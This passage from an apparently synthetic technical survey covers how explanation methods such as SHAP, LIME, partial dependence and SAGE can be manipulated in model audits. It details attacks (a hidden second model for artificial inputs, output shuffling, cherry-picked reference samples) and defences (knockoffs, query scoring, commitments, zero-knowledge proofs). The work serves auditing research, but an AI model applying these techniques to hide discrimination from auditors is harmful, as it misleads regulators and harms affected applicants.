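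These results can't show how tight the limits are. The genetic algorithm may have missed the worst dataset, and the researchers had to estimate the total variation distances, which they acknowledge is prone to error. Since the edits add noise to continuous columns, the original and altered files may share almost no rows, so the exact distance between the files would be close to 1. The estimated distance between the underlying distributions can be much smaller, but a limit calculated from an estimate isn't guaranteed to hold. Counting replaced rows avoids this problem if the defender knows how many the attacker could have replaced.

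### Changes to the model

If the model changes from f to f′ and the data stay the same, partial dependence moves by at most the largest difference between f and f′ on any input. For example, if a retrained model's approval probabilities never differ from the old ones by more than 0.03, its partial dependence curve stays within 0.03 of the old curve. For conditional dependence, only differences on realistic inputs count. Partial dependence also uses unrealistic combinations of features, so altering the model only on those inputs can move the curve.

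If both the model and the data change, the two limits add. For example, if the models differ by 0.03 and 50 of 1,000 reference rows are replaced, partial dependence moves by at most 0.08. But if the lender also trains on the supplied data, replacing 50 rows could change the model by more than 0.03, and none of these results bounds that change.

For accumulated local effects, the limit is

(x − x_min) · the largest difference between the two models' slopes.

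A bound based on the largest difference in slope can be very loose. Suppose model f′ adds 0.01 · sin(100x) to the predictions of model f, where x is income on a scale from 0 to 1. The predictions differ by at most 0.01, but the slopes differ by up to 1. The bound at x = 1 is therefore 1, although the curve moves by at most 0.02.

A feature-effect curve should change when the model changes. Baniecki and colleagues checked this with a weight-randomization test, which adds noise to a network's weights layer by layer, starting from the output. They ran it 20 times on each of six three-layer networks, for tasks that included predicting income, credit risk and heart disease. Partial and conditional dependence changed as expected, but accumulated local effects often changed much less, even when the noise was strong enough to reduce the network's accuracy.

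If a curve barely changes when the network loses what it has learned, it can't reflect much of what the network learned, and its stability under other changes is weak evidence in its favour. However, part of the difference between partial dependence and accumulated local effects may have a harmless cause. Adding 0.2 to every prediction raises partial dependence by 0.2 but leaves every slope unchanged, so accumulated local effects stay the same unless the analyst adds the average prediction back in. The test also used a gradient-based version of accumulated local effects, so the result may not fully apply to the version that uses bins.

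### Limits for local scores

The bounds for changed models build on Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*. They study local methods that score features by removing them, including SHAP, LIME and simply leaving out one feature at a time. If an input changes from x to x′, the list of Shapley scores changes by at most

2√d · L · ‖x − x′‖,

where d is the number of features and the method fills in the missing features from a baseline or from the whole population. With 23 features, L = 0.5 and an input change of size 0.1, the limit is 0.48.

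Methods that fill in missing features from similar people have a weaker guarantee, because changing the input also changes who counts as similar. L becomes L + 2BM, where M limits how fast the distribution of the missing features can change. For two standardized normal features with a correlation of 0.9, M is about 1.5. With predictions between 0 and 1 and B = 1, this adds about 3 to L, compared with about 10 at a correlation of 0.99.

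If the model changes instead of the input, the scores change by at most 2√d times the largest difference between the two models' outputs. Methods that use similar people have an advantage in this case because only differences on realistic inputs affect them. The choice of method therefore depends on whether the defender is more worried about changes to the input or to the model.

Lin and colleagues also found that removal-based scores changed more than two gradient-based methods in weight-randomization tests, which is consistent with the difference between the curves. They describe their limits as conservative in many cases because L and B are worst-case values over all inputs. Training networks with weight decay, which keeps the weights small, made the scores more robust in practice.

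### Limits for averaged importance scores

The same reasoning gives a limit for global importance, computed as the average size of SHAP scores. If predictions lie between 0 and 1, each score lies between −1 and 1 and its size between 0 and 1. Changing which people the analyst explains, with the baselines fixed, moves the average by at most the total variation distance. Changing the baselines can move every score by up to twice the distance. If one file serves both purposes and an attacker replaces m of its n rows, the average moves by at most

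m/n + 2m/n = 3m/n.

Replacing 50 of 1,000 rows can therefore change a feature's importance by at most 0.15, which is more than the whole importance of many features. Narrower ranges give tighter limits. In the earlier example with fixed baselines, the scores for missed payments had absolute values of 0.05 or 0.6, and the attacker's reweighting had a distance of 0.10. The limit is 0.55 × 0.10 = 0.055, exactly the amount by which the importance fell.

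The ranking of two features is guaranteed only when the gap between their importances is large enough. Suppose missed payments have an importance of 0.16 and income has 0.13, and the baselines are fixed. Replacing m of n rows can shrink the gap by up to 2m/n, so the order is guaranteed only if the attacker replaces fewer than 15 of 1,000 rows. An attacker who swaps people with missed payments for people without them, as in the earlier example, would need about 55 swaps to change the order.

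*Efficient and Accurate Explanation Estimation with Distribution Compression* (Baniecki, Casalicchio and colleagues, 2024) states similar limits for partial dependence, accumulated local effects and SAGE, but replaces total variation with an estimate of the maximum mean discrepancy. The theorem uses a version equal to the square root of the integrated squared difference between two smoothed densities. A defender can estimate it from samples, but it depends on the units of measurement. If the values of x₂ in the toy example were 100 times as large, the discrepancy would fall from 0.5 to 0.05, while the curve would still move by 0.25, five times the stated limit. The limit does hold if every feature lies between 0 and 1, but then it is never tighter than the one based on total variation. The paper uses the discrepancy mainly to choose small samples that represent a dataset well. These samples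 were often as accurate as random samples two to three times as large.

Exact ranges would be better than bounds, but they are hard to compute. Cifuentes, Bertossi and colleagues (2024), in *The Distributional Uncertainty of the SHAP Score in Explainable Machine Learning*, consider models with independent yes/no features. Given an interval for how common each feature is, their method finds the lowest and highest SHAP score that a single prediction could have. The score is linear in each frequency when the others are fixed, so the extremes occur when every frequency is at either the top or the bottom of its interval. With 8 features there are 256 such combinations, but with 23 there are more than 8 million. Deciding whether a score can exceed a given value is NP-complete even for decision trees, so no known algorithm is fast in every case.

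The method was applied to a decision tree that predicted whether California house prices were above average. The intervals came from repeated samples of the data. When each sample contained 12.8% of the data, the full ranking of the features still depended on the distribution for 10 of 20 randomly chosen predictions. The highest average of absolute scores over a fixed list of people would still occur at one of these combinations, but the lowest might not.

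*Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (Gnasso, 2026) bounds the error in a version of SAGE that fills in missing features from similar people. The bound applies when each feature's own distribution is correct but the assumed dependence between features is wrong. A data supplier who altered only the correlations would cause the same kind of change. The bound is proportional to the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true and assumed dependence. With predictions between 0 and 1, however, its constants make it uninformative after even a small error in the assumed dependence. Even after centring, the bound reaches 0.25, the highest importance any feature can have, when two features assumed to be independent have a correlation of about 0.06.

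Retraining can also change averaged scores. According to *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete when features are strongly correlated. If the differences between retrained models are roughly independent of the differences between people, averaged rankings change no more often than local rankings on average. *Aggregate Models, Not Explanations* (2026) splits SAGE's error into a part that shrinks as the sample grows and a part due to the model's prediction errors. More reference data reduces only the first part, so an analyst who wants to know which features matter in the world, not just in this model, also needs a better model.

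## Importance scores and what a model does on unrealistic inputs

An attacker who builds the model can leave the reference data alone and exploit the artificial inputs that explanation methods feed to the model. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2024), in *Why You Should Not Trust Interpretations in Machine Learning*, studied French car-insurance records in which drivers' ages and years since getting a licence are correlated at about 0.92. To compute partial dependence at age 20, an analyst sets every driver's age to 20, including people who have held a licence for 50 years. Permutation importance shuffles ages between drivers and produces similar records. SHAP may combine one driver's age with a baseline driver's years since getting a licence. LIME adds random noise to every feature.

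Records like these are off-data inputs, which are feature combinations that an explanation method creates and that almost never occur in real data. Accumulated local effects mostly avoid them by changing a feature only in small steps. A model has few or no training examples of such inputs, so its outputs there are unreliable even if nobody has tampered with it. Real customers almost never have these combinations, so the model's owner can choose the outputs for them freely with almost no effect on the model's daily use.

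### A second model for artificial inputs

Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, combined a discriminatory model f with a harmless-looking model ψ:

a(x) = f(x) if x looks real, and ψ(x) otherwise.

To decide which inputs look real, they trained a random forest to tell real records from ones that LIME or SHAP had altered. On the German credit records, the model f used only gender, and the model ψ used the loan rate as a percentage of income. On the other datasets, f used only race, and ψ used one or two invented features unrelated to race. They then explained the combined model's predictions for people or communities outside the training data.

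| Data | LIME ranks the harmless feature first | SHAP no longer ranks race or gender first | Real decisions that still match f in the SHAP attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Florida criminal records | 100% | 84% | 91% |
| Crime in US communities | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| German credit | 91% | 85% | 80% |

These figures are for attacks with one harmless feature. With two harmless features, the attack on SHAP removed race from first place in only 67% of the Florida cases and 71% of the communities. SHAP scores must add up to a fixed total, and when no single feature accounts for that total, SHAP spreads it over several features, including race.

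The attack on LIME left every real decision unchanged, but the attack on SHAP changed some, because the detector mistook some real records for artificial ones and the combined model then treated those people fairly. Slack and colleagues also varied the detector's quality, measured by its F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1. The attack on LIME worked very well once the score passed 0.8. SHAP began to give misleading rankings at about 0.45, but hiding race completely required a very accurate detector.

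### Drawing a chosen partial-dependence curve

Xin and colleagues extended this attack to partial dependence, where the attacker can aim for a particular curve. At a given age, let λ be the share of altered records that the detector flags as artificial, ρ the average output of f on the rest, and γ the output that the attacker assigns to the flagged records. The curve's height at that age is

(1 − λ)ρ + λγ,

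and the attacker solves for γ. Suppose ρ is 0.30, the attacker wants a height of 0.20, and the detector flags 40% of the records. Then γ = (0.20 − 0.6 × 0.30)/0.4 = 0.05. If the detector flags only 10%, γ would have to be −0.7, which no probability can be. For outputs between 0 and 1, the attacker can place the curve only within a band of width λ, so a feature that is nearly independent of the others is hard to hide. The attacker can widen the band by making the detector less strict, but the combined model then changes more decisions about real people.

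On about 100,000 insurance records, a single altered model produced nearly flat curves for both the driver's age and the vehicle's value. On the Florida records, the attack flattened the curves for age and race. The attack also worked without strong correlations between features. In a simulation with six features, where every pair had a correlation of only 0.3, it flattened the curve of a feature that mattered and created a rising curve for one that had no effect, while keeping 92% of the original predictions. Permutation importance also fell for the first feature and rose for the second.

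Regulators use such plots. According to Xin and colleagues, under guidelines from the US National Association of Insurance Commissioners, insurers that set rates with tree-based models should supply plots of how each predictor relates to the outcome. Inspecting the data does not reveal the attack, because the attacker alters the model and leaves the data unchanged.

Xin and colleagues suggest plotting a separate curve for each person, since a partial-dependence curve is the average of these curves. On the Florida records, the individual curves looked abnormal after the attack, but only when the plot showed all of them. The 10th and 90th percentile curves revealed much less, and an attacker might be able to make the attack less visible. They also recommend checking the correlations between features first, but this would have given little warning in the simulation, where the correlations were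 too weak to see in a scatter plot.

### Filling in missing features realistically

A defender can remove the attacker's opportunity by giving the model only realistic inputs. SAGE, the global relative of SHAP, does this by definition. For a group of known features S, Covert and colleagues replace the model's prediction with the average prediction among people who share those features:

f_S(x_S) = 𝔼[f(X) | X_S = x_S].

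The reduction in error that SAGE credits to the group is

v(S) = 𝔼[ℓ(f_∅, Y)] − 𝔼[ℓ(f_S(X_S), Y)],

where f_∅ is the model's average prediction and Y is the true outcome. The average in f_S covers only combinations that occur in the population, so a detector has nothing to detect.

That average is hard to compute. The number of groups doubles with every added feature, and each group has its own conditional distribution. An analyst can look for real people who share the known values, but there may be very few. The analyst can instead assume that the data follow a normal distribution, but that may be wrong. For convenience, analysts often draw the missing features independently of the known ones, which brings back the off-data inputs and makes SAGE vulnerable to the same attack as SHAP.

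Knockoffs provide realistic inputs with less computation. A knockoff is an artificial copy of a person's record. First, swapping any set of features with their copies must leave the joint distribution of originals and copies unchanged. Second, the copies must contain no information about the outcome beyond what the originals contain. Because of the first property, a record that takes some features from the original and the rest from the knockoff has the same distribution as real records, so the analyst can generate the knockoffs once and use them for every group of features.

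In a repeat of the German credit experiment, ordinary SHAP ranked the loan rate as the most important feature, while SHAP with ten knockoffs per applicant ranked gender first for most test cases. Retraining the detector on knockoff records did not make the attack work. A detector that rarely flagged records as artificial failed to hide the influence of gender. One that flagged enough records to hide it also flagged many real applicants, so the lender would have had to treat those applicants fairly too.

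A simulation with four correlated features and 1,000 rows tested SAGE. With independent draws, the attack hid the most important feature whenever the correlation was 0.5 or more, but the feature stayed visible with knockoffs at every correlation from 0 to 0.9. The test favoured knockoffs because the features and the model that generated the knockoffs both followed a normal distribution. On real data, an imperfect generator may leave traces that a detector can learn to recognise.

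Knockoffs also have a drawback when features are strongly correlated. The generator uses all of a person's values, including the ones it is supposed to replace, so the copy can end up very close to the original. For two standard normal features with a correlation of 0.9, if the generator treats both alike, each Gaussian knockoff has a correlation of at least 0.8 with its own original. If the model outputs x₂, the average size of the score for x₂ is 0.80 with independent draws, but 0.37 with the knockoffs least correlated with their originals. If the correlation between the features rises to 0.99, the knockoff figure falls to 0.11. If the features are always equal, the knockoff is identical to the original and every score is zero.

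### Checking the answers to the queries

An auditor can also keep SHAP or LIME as they are and look for suspicious answers. Carmichael and Scheirer (2023), in *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers*, start with realistic records that the auditor has collected independently, and get the model's decision on each. For every query that the explanation method generates, they find the 15 nearest of these records. Let d_same be the distance to the farthest of the 15 that received the same decision as the query, and d_other the distance to the farthest that received a different one. The query's score is

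d_other / (d_other + d_same).

If a group is empty, its distance counts as infinite. A query that the model approves scores 0 if the model refused all 15 neighbours and 1 if it approved them all. A low score means the model's answer is unusual for that kind of person.

To test for an attack, the auditor measures the signed area between the cumulative distributions of scores for real held-out records and for the artificial queries. A large positive area means the model's answers are less predictable on the queries than on real people's records.

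| Data | LIME, no attack | LIME, attack | SHAP, no attack | SHAP, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Florida criminal records | 0.11 | 0.30 | −0.02 | 0.20 to 0.25 |
| German credit | 0.07 | 0.18 | −0.05 | 0.12 |
| Crime in US communities | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.12 to 0.13 |

For SHAP, any threshold from 0 to 0.12 caught every attack without a false alarm, but for LIME only thresholds between 0.11 and 0.12 did. An auditor who didn't have these results could easily choose 0.15 and miss the attack on the communities data. LIME's queries are so unrealistic that even an unaltered model's outputs look odd.

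The auditor can also use these scores to repair an explanation, by discarding low-scoring queries and generating new ones until there are enough. Carmichael and Scheirer used rank correlation to measure how well the ranking of features matched the features the model really used. For LIME on the Florida records, an attack with two invented features lowered the correlation from 0.31 to 0.10, and the repair brought it back to 0.31. The repair only partly succeeded in one LIME test on the communities data, where race rose to second place but not first.

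Every attack in these tests followed Slack and colleagues' design and used a model that relied on a single sensitive feature. Carmichael and Scheirer did not consider a company that runs the attack only some of the time, but they did discuss one that notices a run of similar queries and switches to its harmless model. The auditor could respond by mixing queries about different people, though Carmichael and Scheirer did not test this. Knockoff imputation may need the same precaution, because many slight variations of one applicant look suspicious even if each is realistic.

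*SHLIME* (Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues, 2025) proposes multiplying each feature's LIME score by its SHAP score. On the Florida records, the accuracy of the combined explanations stayed above 0.8 until the attacker's detector reached an F1 score of about 0.75, and then fell gradually. This is weak evidence of robustness because the detectors were built to fool LIME or SHAP, and Chauhan and colleagues acknowledge that a fair comparison would need a detector designed for the combination. They also leave open whether the product explains ordinary models well. The product is zero if either score is, so an attacker who fully hides race from LIME also removes it from the product, whatever score SHAP gives it. Two negative scores also multiply to a positive one.

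### Shuffled outputs

Using realistic inputs doesn't protect against every change to the model. *Fooling SHAP with Output Shuffling Attacks* (Yuan and Dasgupta, 2024) describes software that scores people in batches. A company that hosts someone else's model can add a step that reassigns the scores within each batch. If a woman scores 0.8 and a man 0.6, the step swaps their scores, which leaves the average at 0.7.

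Shapley values depend on such averages. When gender is among the known features, everyone in the batch that SHAP creates has the same gender, so no swaps occur. When gender is unknown, the batch is mixed and swaps occur, but they leave the average unchanged. So if the original model ignores gender, adding gender to the known features never changes the average, and gender's exact Shapley value is zero.

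The standard SHAP software did detect some of these attacks. Yuan and Dasgupta started with a score based only on the loan rate in the German credit data and reassigned the scores so that every man scored above every woman. SHAP ranked gender first for 67.1% of applicants. When the attack affected only the top 15% of scores, SHAP ranked gender first for 1.7% of applicants and second for another 25.8%. A lender that approves only the highest-scoring applicants would still get most of the benefit from this milder attack. LIME detected strong shuffling better than SHAP, but on university admissions data both gave almost no weight to the feature behind a single round of swaps between neighbours in the ranking.

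The auditor could submit people one at a time, which would force the attacker to remember earlier queries. The auditor could also run a simple consistency check by submitting the same applicant in several different batches, since a model that scores individuals should return the same score each time. Yuan and Dasgupta suggest both kinds of defence but test neither. The consistency check would be less useful for software meant to rank people against each other, because a score can then legitimately depend on who else is in the batch.

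### Two models with the same scores

Realistic imputation defeats the attack that uses a second model, but it can assign importance to a feature that the model never uses. Suppose a lender knows each applicant's postcode and region. Postcodes A and B are in the north, and C and D are in the south. Each postcode has a quarter of the applicants. The lender could use either of two models.

The deceptive model gives real applicants an approval probability of 0.4 in A and C and 0.6 in B and D. For impossible records, such as a northern postcode in the south, it returns 0.8 for A and C and 0.2 for B and D. The plain model does not use postcodes and returns 0.6 in the north and 0.4 in the south.

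For an applicant from postcode A, ordinary SHAP, which draws missing features independently, gives the postcode a score of 0 when explaining the deceptive model. The average prediction is 0.5. If SHAP fixes the postcode first, the region is equally likely to be north or south, so the average becomes (0.4 + 0.8)/2 = 0.6, a rise of 0.1. If it fixes the region first, the average over all four postcodes is still 0.5, and fixing the postcode then lowers the prediction to 0.4, a fall of 0.1. These changes cancel, which gives the score of 0. The postcode's score is 0 for every other real applicant too, even though their approval probabilities differ only by postcode.

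The table shows the average size of the scores for both models.

| How the analyst computes the scores | Deceptive model: postcode | Deceptive model: region | Plain model: postcode | Plain model: region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent draws, averaged over real applicants | 0 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Independent draws, averaged over mixed records | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Draws from people who share the known features | 0.10 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
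| Knockoffs | 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Ordinary SHAP gives the two models identical scores, so an auditor relying on it could not tell them apart. Drawing the values of unknown features from people who share the known ones exposes the deceptive model, but it also gives the postcode half of the credit in the plain model. This is because the postcode determines the region, so either one predicts the decision equally well. SAGE would split the credit equally for the same reason.

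Knockoffs assign no importance to a feature that the model ignores everywhere, because replacing that feature cannot change the output. But a knockoff of a northern applicant must also be northern, since combining the two records could otherwise produce an impossible one. The region therefore never changes, and knockoffs assign it no importance even in the plain model, which uses only the region.

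### When a low score justifies dropping a feature

Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025), in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, show that the common practice of averaging the sizes of SHAP scores and ignoring the features with low averages can fail completely. Using a linear program, they construct a function on a ring-shaped set of points for which one feature's score is zero at every real point, although the function clearly depends on that feature.

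Their remedy is to average over mixed records, in which each feature has its usual distribution but is independent of the others. The analyst shuffles each column separately and runs SHAP on the result. In the lending example, this raises the deceptive model's postcode score from 0 to 0.10, because half of the mixed records are impossible and the postcode has an absolute score of 0.2 in each of them.

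Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that a feature's score is zero on every possible mixed record only if the model ignores the feature on all of them. They also prove a version for small scores. Suppose outputs lie between 0 and 1, the model has d features, and the feature's average score over mixed records, with mixed baselines too, is at most ε. Then some function g that ignores the feature satisfies

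𝔼[(f(X) − g(X))²] < d²ε,

where X is a mixed record. A similar result holds for KernelSHAP, the most popular way to approximate SHAP scores, with an added term for its sampling error. The proof covers any model, including one that someone built to deceive the auditor.

The factor d² makes the result hard to use. Always answering 0.5 gives a squared error of at most 0.25, so the limit improves on this only if d²ε is below 0.25. With 23 features, ε would have to be less than about 0.0005, or about 0.00002 to guarantee a typical error of 0.1. Most features in a working model have much larger scores, including many that an analyst would call unimportant.

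The theorem also measures the error on mixed records, which may look nothing like real people. Suppose ten yes/no features always agree, and half of the population answers yes to all of them. Only 2 in 1,024 mixed records have ten matching answers. A model could discriminate among real people and behave harmlessly on the other 1,022 combinations. The feature it discriminates by would then have a very small average score. The squared error on real people could be up to 512 times the squared error on mixed records. The theorem rules out a score of exactly zero, but the feature could still come last in the ranking.

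A high score on mixed records can mislead in the opposite direction. If a model used postcodes only for impossible records, the postcode would get a positive score even though no real applicant's decision depended on it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues stress that there are better ways to select features, and offer their change as a safeguard for people who already use SHAP to do so.

### Matching the method to the audit question

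Mixed records work well for checking whether a lender has obeyed a rule against feeding postcodes into its model. If the model ignores postcodes, their importance score is zero on every record, apart from sampling error in the baselines, so a clearly positive score shows that the model responds to postcodes on at least some records. The auditor would then have to check whether postcodes affect the model's output for any real applicant.

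If the concern is that decisions differ between postcodes for any reason, it is better to draw from people who share the known features. The credit this gives to an unused postcode is useful because it shows that decisions vary with postcode through the region. Covert and colleagues also note that crediting unused features may be desirable in some cases. But the score is not evidence that the lender broke a rule against using postcodes as an input.

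If the auditor suspects that a second model handles artificial inputs, knockoffs and the check on query answers are the most direct ways to test for it. A low knockoff score doesn't rule out that the model uses a feature if that feature is strongly correlated with others, as the plain model's region shows.

In the lending example, an auditor could tell the deceptive model from the plain one without an importance score by comparing real applicants from A and B, who live in the same region. The deceptive model approves 40% of one group and 60% of the other, while the plain model approves both at the same rate. This comparison needs enough real people who differ in one feature and match on the rest, and with many correlated features there may be none.

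## When an interested party supplies the reference data

Comparing real applicants works only if the auditor has a fair sample of them, and the company under audit often supplies that sample. Laberge and colleagues designed their reweighting attack for this kind of audit. The attack shrinks a sensitive feature's score.

### Explaining a gap between two groups

The auditor first asks for the model's output for everyone in the company's dataset, along with each person's value of the sensitive feature. The company agrees, because this reveals nothing else about these people. If the outputs show that women have a lower average approval probability than men, the company replies that the gap doesn't prove the model uses sex. This can be a fair defence. In a simulated example about a job that requires heavy lifting, hiring depended only on height and muscle mass, yet 73% of the men and 11% of the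 women were hired.

To check the company's claim, the auditor divides the gap among the features. This requires full records, and the company wants to keep most of them private, so the two sides agree that the company will send the records of M people from each group. The auditor can query the model on any input.

Let φᵢ(f, x, z) be the local Shapley score of feature i when the auditor explains person x with person z as the baseline. The people to explain come from the disadvantaged group, called the foreground, and the baselines come from the other group, called the background. The global Shapley value is

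Φᵢ = 𝔼[φᵢ(f, x, z)], with x from the foreground and z from the background.

The auditor estimates it by averaging over all M² pairs (40,000 for M = 200). Unlike the importance scores in earlier sections, these scores keep their signs. Each pair's scores add up to f(x) − f(z), so the global values add up to the gap between the groups' average outputs.

Suppose a lender's model gives every man an approval probability of 0.7. It gives women with high incomes 0.7 and women with low incomes 0.4. Half of the men and half of the women have high incomes, so women average 0.55 and the gap between women and men is −0.15.

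| Woman's income | Man's income | Score for sex | Score for income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | −0.30 | 0 |
| Low | High | −0.15 | −0.15 |
| High | Low | −0.15 | +0.15 |
| High | High | 0 | 0 |

The four kinds of pair are equally common, so the global value is −0.15 for sex, which accounts for the whole gap, and 0 for income.

### Choosing the baselines

Now the lender draws the women at random but sends only men with high incomes. The second and fourth rows of the table remain, and both global values become −0.075, so income seems to explain half of the gap. The men in the sample are all real, and the model gives them the same output as every other man.

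As with the shape of a partial-dependence curve, the attack needs an interaction between features. Here, the effect of sex depends on income.

With real data, the company first computes Φₛ(zⱼ), the sensitive feature's average score against each possible baseline zⱼ. It then looks for weights ωⱼ on the baselines that minimize

β Σⱼ ωⱼ Φₛ(zⱼ) + λ · W.

Here β is 1 or −1, matching the sign of the original score, so minimizing the first term moves the score towards zero. W is the Wasserstein distance between the model's outputs before and after the reweighting, and λ sets how much that distance counts. A standard network-flow algorithm solves the problem exactly. The company then draws its sample using the resulting weights.

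The attack is adaptive because the company uses the auditor's own tests to choose λ. It runs them on 100 samples for each value and keeps the value that shrinks the score most while the tests flag fewer than 10% of the samples. The m/n limit on the effect of replaced rows offers no protection, because the company chooses every man in the sample.

### Testing the sample's outputs

The auditor checks whether the outputs in the sample look like a random draw from the full list. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test measures the largest difference between two cumulative distributions. The Wald test measures how many standard errors separate the sample's average output from the whole group's average.

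Running two tests on each of two groups gives four chances of a false alarm. To keep the overall false alarm rate at 5% or less, the auditor divides 5% by four and runs each test at a significance level of 1.25%, a method called the Bonferroni correction. When Laberge and colleagues tried the checks on honest samples, the false alarm rate stayed within the limit.

| Data | Sensitive feature | Gap in average output | Honest samples flagged | Median reduction in the feature's score |
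|---|---|---|---|---|
| Florida criminal records | Race | 0.11–0.12 | 4.0–4.6% | About 90% |
| Bank marketing | Age | 0.10–0.11 | 4.9–5.0% | About 90% |
| US census | Gender | 0.19–0.20 | 4.2–4.3% | About 50% |
| Crime in US communities | Share of white residents | 0.50–0.54 | 3.8–4.2% | About 50% |

The ranges cover random forests and boosted trees on all four datasets, but neural networks only on the criminal and census records, because exact Shapley values take too long to compute for neural networks with many features. The last column summarizes 46 attacks with 200 people per group. Even on the census and communities data, the most successful attack removed about 90% of the score. In one census example, gender went from the most negative score to sixth place.

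The tests rarely detect the reweighted samples, so an auditor who treated every alarm as fraud would catch fewer than 1 in 10 dishonest companies. The auditor would also accuse up to 1 in 20 honest ones.

Part of the problem is that the tests tolerate large differences. With 200 people per group, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test detects a difference only when the two cumulative distributions differ by about 0.16 or more at some point. The auditor could lower this threshold to about 0.11 by comparing the sample with the full list of outputs rather than another random sample of 200. The Wald test allows the average to differ by about 0.18 standard deviations. Tighter thresholds would not help in the lending example, because all the men have the same output, and no test on outputs could detect the selection, however large the sample.

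The attack may hide one feature but leave related ones visible, so Laberge and colleagues also tried to hide gender, relationship and marital status together on the census data. In these preliminary tests, two of the three scores shrank considerably, while the third stayed about the same or became slightly more negative. The attack covers only Shapley values computed by filling in missing features without regard to the known ones, and the researchers left versions with realistic imputation to future work.

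### Testing inputs and requiring larger samples

In the lending example, the auditor could detect the selection by comparing the men's incomes in the sample with those in the full dataset. Lafargue, Laurindo Monteiro and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness*, examined how well tests on inputs and outputs work together. Instead of Shapley values, they studied a fairness measure that divides the approval rate of the less favoured group by that of the more favoured one. Regulators often require this ratio to be at least 0.8.

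In their scenario, the company picks the sample and an auditor computes the ratio. A supervisory authority with access to the full dataset then uses seven tests to check whether the sample is representative. Some tests cover only group membership and decisions, while others also cover the remaining features. Most of them compare the sample's distance from the full data with the distances of honest random samples of the same size. The company knows the tests, draws many samples and submits the fairest-looking one that passes all seven.

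| Data | True ratio | Best undetected ratio, 10% sample | Best undetected ratio, 20% sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census income (1994) | 0.30 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| Employment | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.36 |
| Income (newer census data) | 0.67 | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| Mobility | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Public health insurance | 0.32 | 0.35 | No improvement |
| Travel time to work | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Bank-account fraud | 0.35 | 1.00 | 0.80 |

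Larger samples constrained the company more on every dataset, but it could still reach 0.8 on three of the seven. Two of these had true ratios not far below 0.8. In the fraud data, only about 1% of outcomes are positive, so the company needed to change few people. Attacks that edited people's features were easy to detect. The most successful attacks reweighted real people or replaced some of them with others from the dataset.

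A Shapley score is harder to protect in this way because it depends on how all the features combine, and tests on many features at once tend to have little power. The auditor also needs the full inputs for comparison, and an auditor who has them could draw a sample directly instead of using the company's. Input tests therefore make most sense in the arrangement that Lafargue and colleagues describe, where an authority with full access checks the work of auditors who lack it.

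The company could release the distribution of each feature separately, which would expose the lender's selection of high earners. But the lender could respond by choosing a group of people that matches each of those distributions and differs only in how the features combine.

### Letting the auditor draw the sample

Lafargue and colleagues advise auditors not to let the company choose the sample freely. Privacy is a weak objection, because the company has already agreed to hand over M records per group, and random records need not reveal more than chosen ones. In the lending example, a random sample of 200 people per group would give an estimate of −0.15 for the sex score, with a standard error of 0.0075. The lender obtained −0.075 by choosing which men to include, and that value is ten standard errors away from the random-sample estimate.

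The company must fix its list of records before the draw. Otherwise it could wait for the auditor to ask for record 4,217 and then decide whose record that is. A cryptographic commitment prevents this. It is a string computed from the data that reveals nothing about them and keeps the company from substituting different data later.

The draw must also be fair. *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) presents a system for local explanations in which the company commits to a secret random number before the other side sends its own. The sum of the two numbers determines the draws, so neither side controls them. The same procedure could select records for an audit. The company would commit to each record, reveal the selected ones, and let the auditor check them against the commitments.

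The list of outputs can serve as a rough commitment even without cryptography. The auditor could pick entries from it at random, ask for the records behind them, and query the model to check that each record gives the listed output. The company would struggle to substitute another real person's record if the outputs have many decimal places and rarely coincide, but it could do so easily in the lending example, where all the men have the same output.

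Neither method shows that the dataset is complete. A company can leave people out, or invent some, before it commits. The auditor would need outside evidence, such as the decision letters that applicants received. It would also help if the company had to commit to each record when it makes the decision, before it knows which feature an auditor will ask about.

### Proving that the computation was honest

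A zero-knowledge proof lets a company show that it performed a computation correctly on committed data without revealing the data. Yadav and colleagues use such proofs for LIME. A bank, for example, commits to its model's weights, then gives each customer a prediction, an explanation and a proof that it computed the explanation from the committed model by the agreed procedure.

Proving every step of LIME would be slow, so the bank only has to prove that the coefficients of LIME's linear model are close to the best possible fit. For neural networks with two layers of 16 units and explanations based on 300 artificial inputs, generating a proof took at most about 1.5 minutes and checking it about 0.12 seconds.

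A global Shapley value would take more computation. With 200 people per group, the company could estimate one feature's score by choosing a random order of features for each of the 40,000 pairs and running the model twice per pair. That is 80,000 model runs, about 267 times the 300 needed for one LIME explanation. If the time grew in proportion, the proof would take five to seven hours. This seems acceptable for an occasional audit, although the models here were tiny.

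Such a proof alone would not stop biased sampling. In the audit that Laberge and colleagues describe, the auditor computes the scores, so the computation can already be trusted. The proof would also have to cover how the company selected the records. Better still, the company could prove the score for its whole committed dataset, and then it would not have to disclose any records.

Other systems contain parts of this. *ZK-Value* (2026) proves Shapley-type scores on committed data, but it scores data points instead of features. *FairZK* (2025) proves that a committed model meets limits on unfairness between groups. It recommends keeping the test data secret from the model's owner, who could otherwise make the model fair only on those data. Such a proof has to link the data to the model's outputs. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) discusses an auditing scheme without that link,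 in which the company supplies both the data and the predictions and can cheat by changing the predictions.

Trusted hardware is an alternative to these proofs. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth et al., 2025) proposes loading the model, the data and the audit code into an isolated part of a computer that certifies what it ran. This avoids the heavy computation of zero-knowledge proofs, but the auditor has to trust the hardware.

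None of these methods can stop a company from building a deceptive model. Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that a company can train a model to give harmless explanations alongside biased predictions. A company could also commit to a model that treats artificial inputs differently from real ones and still pass every check on the computation.

### Recoding features before the audit

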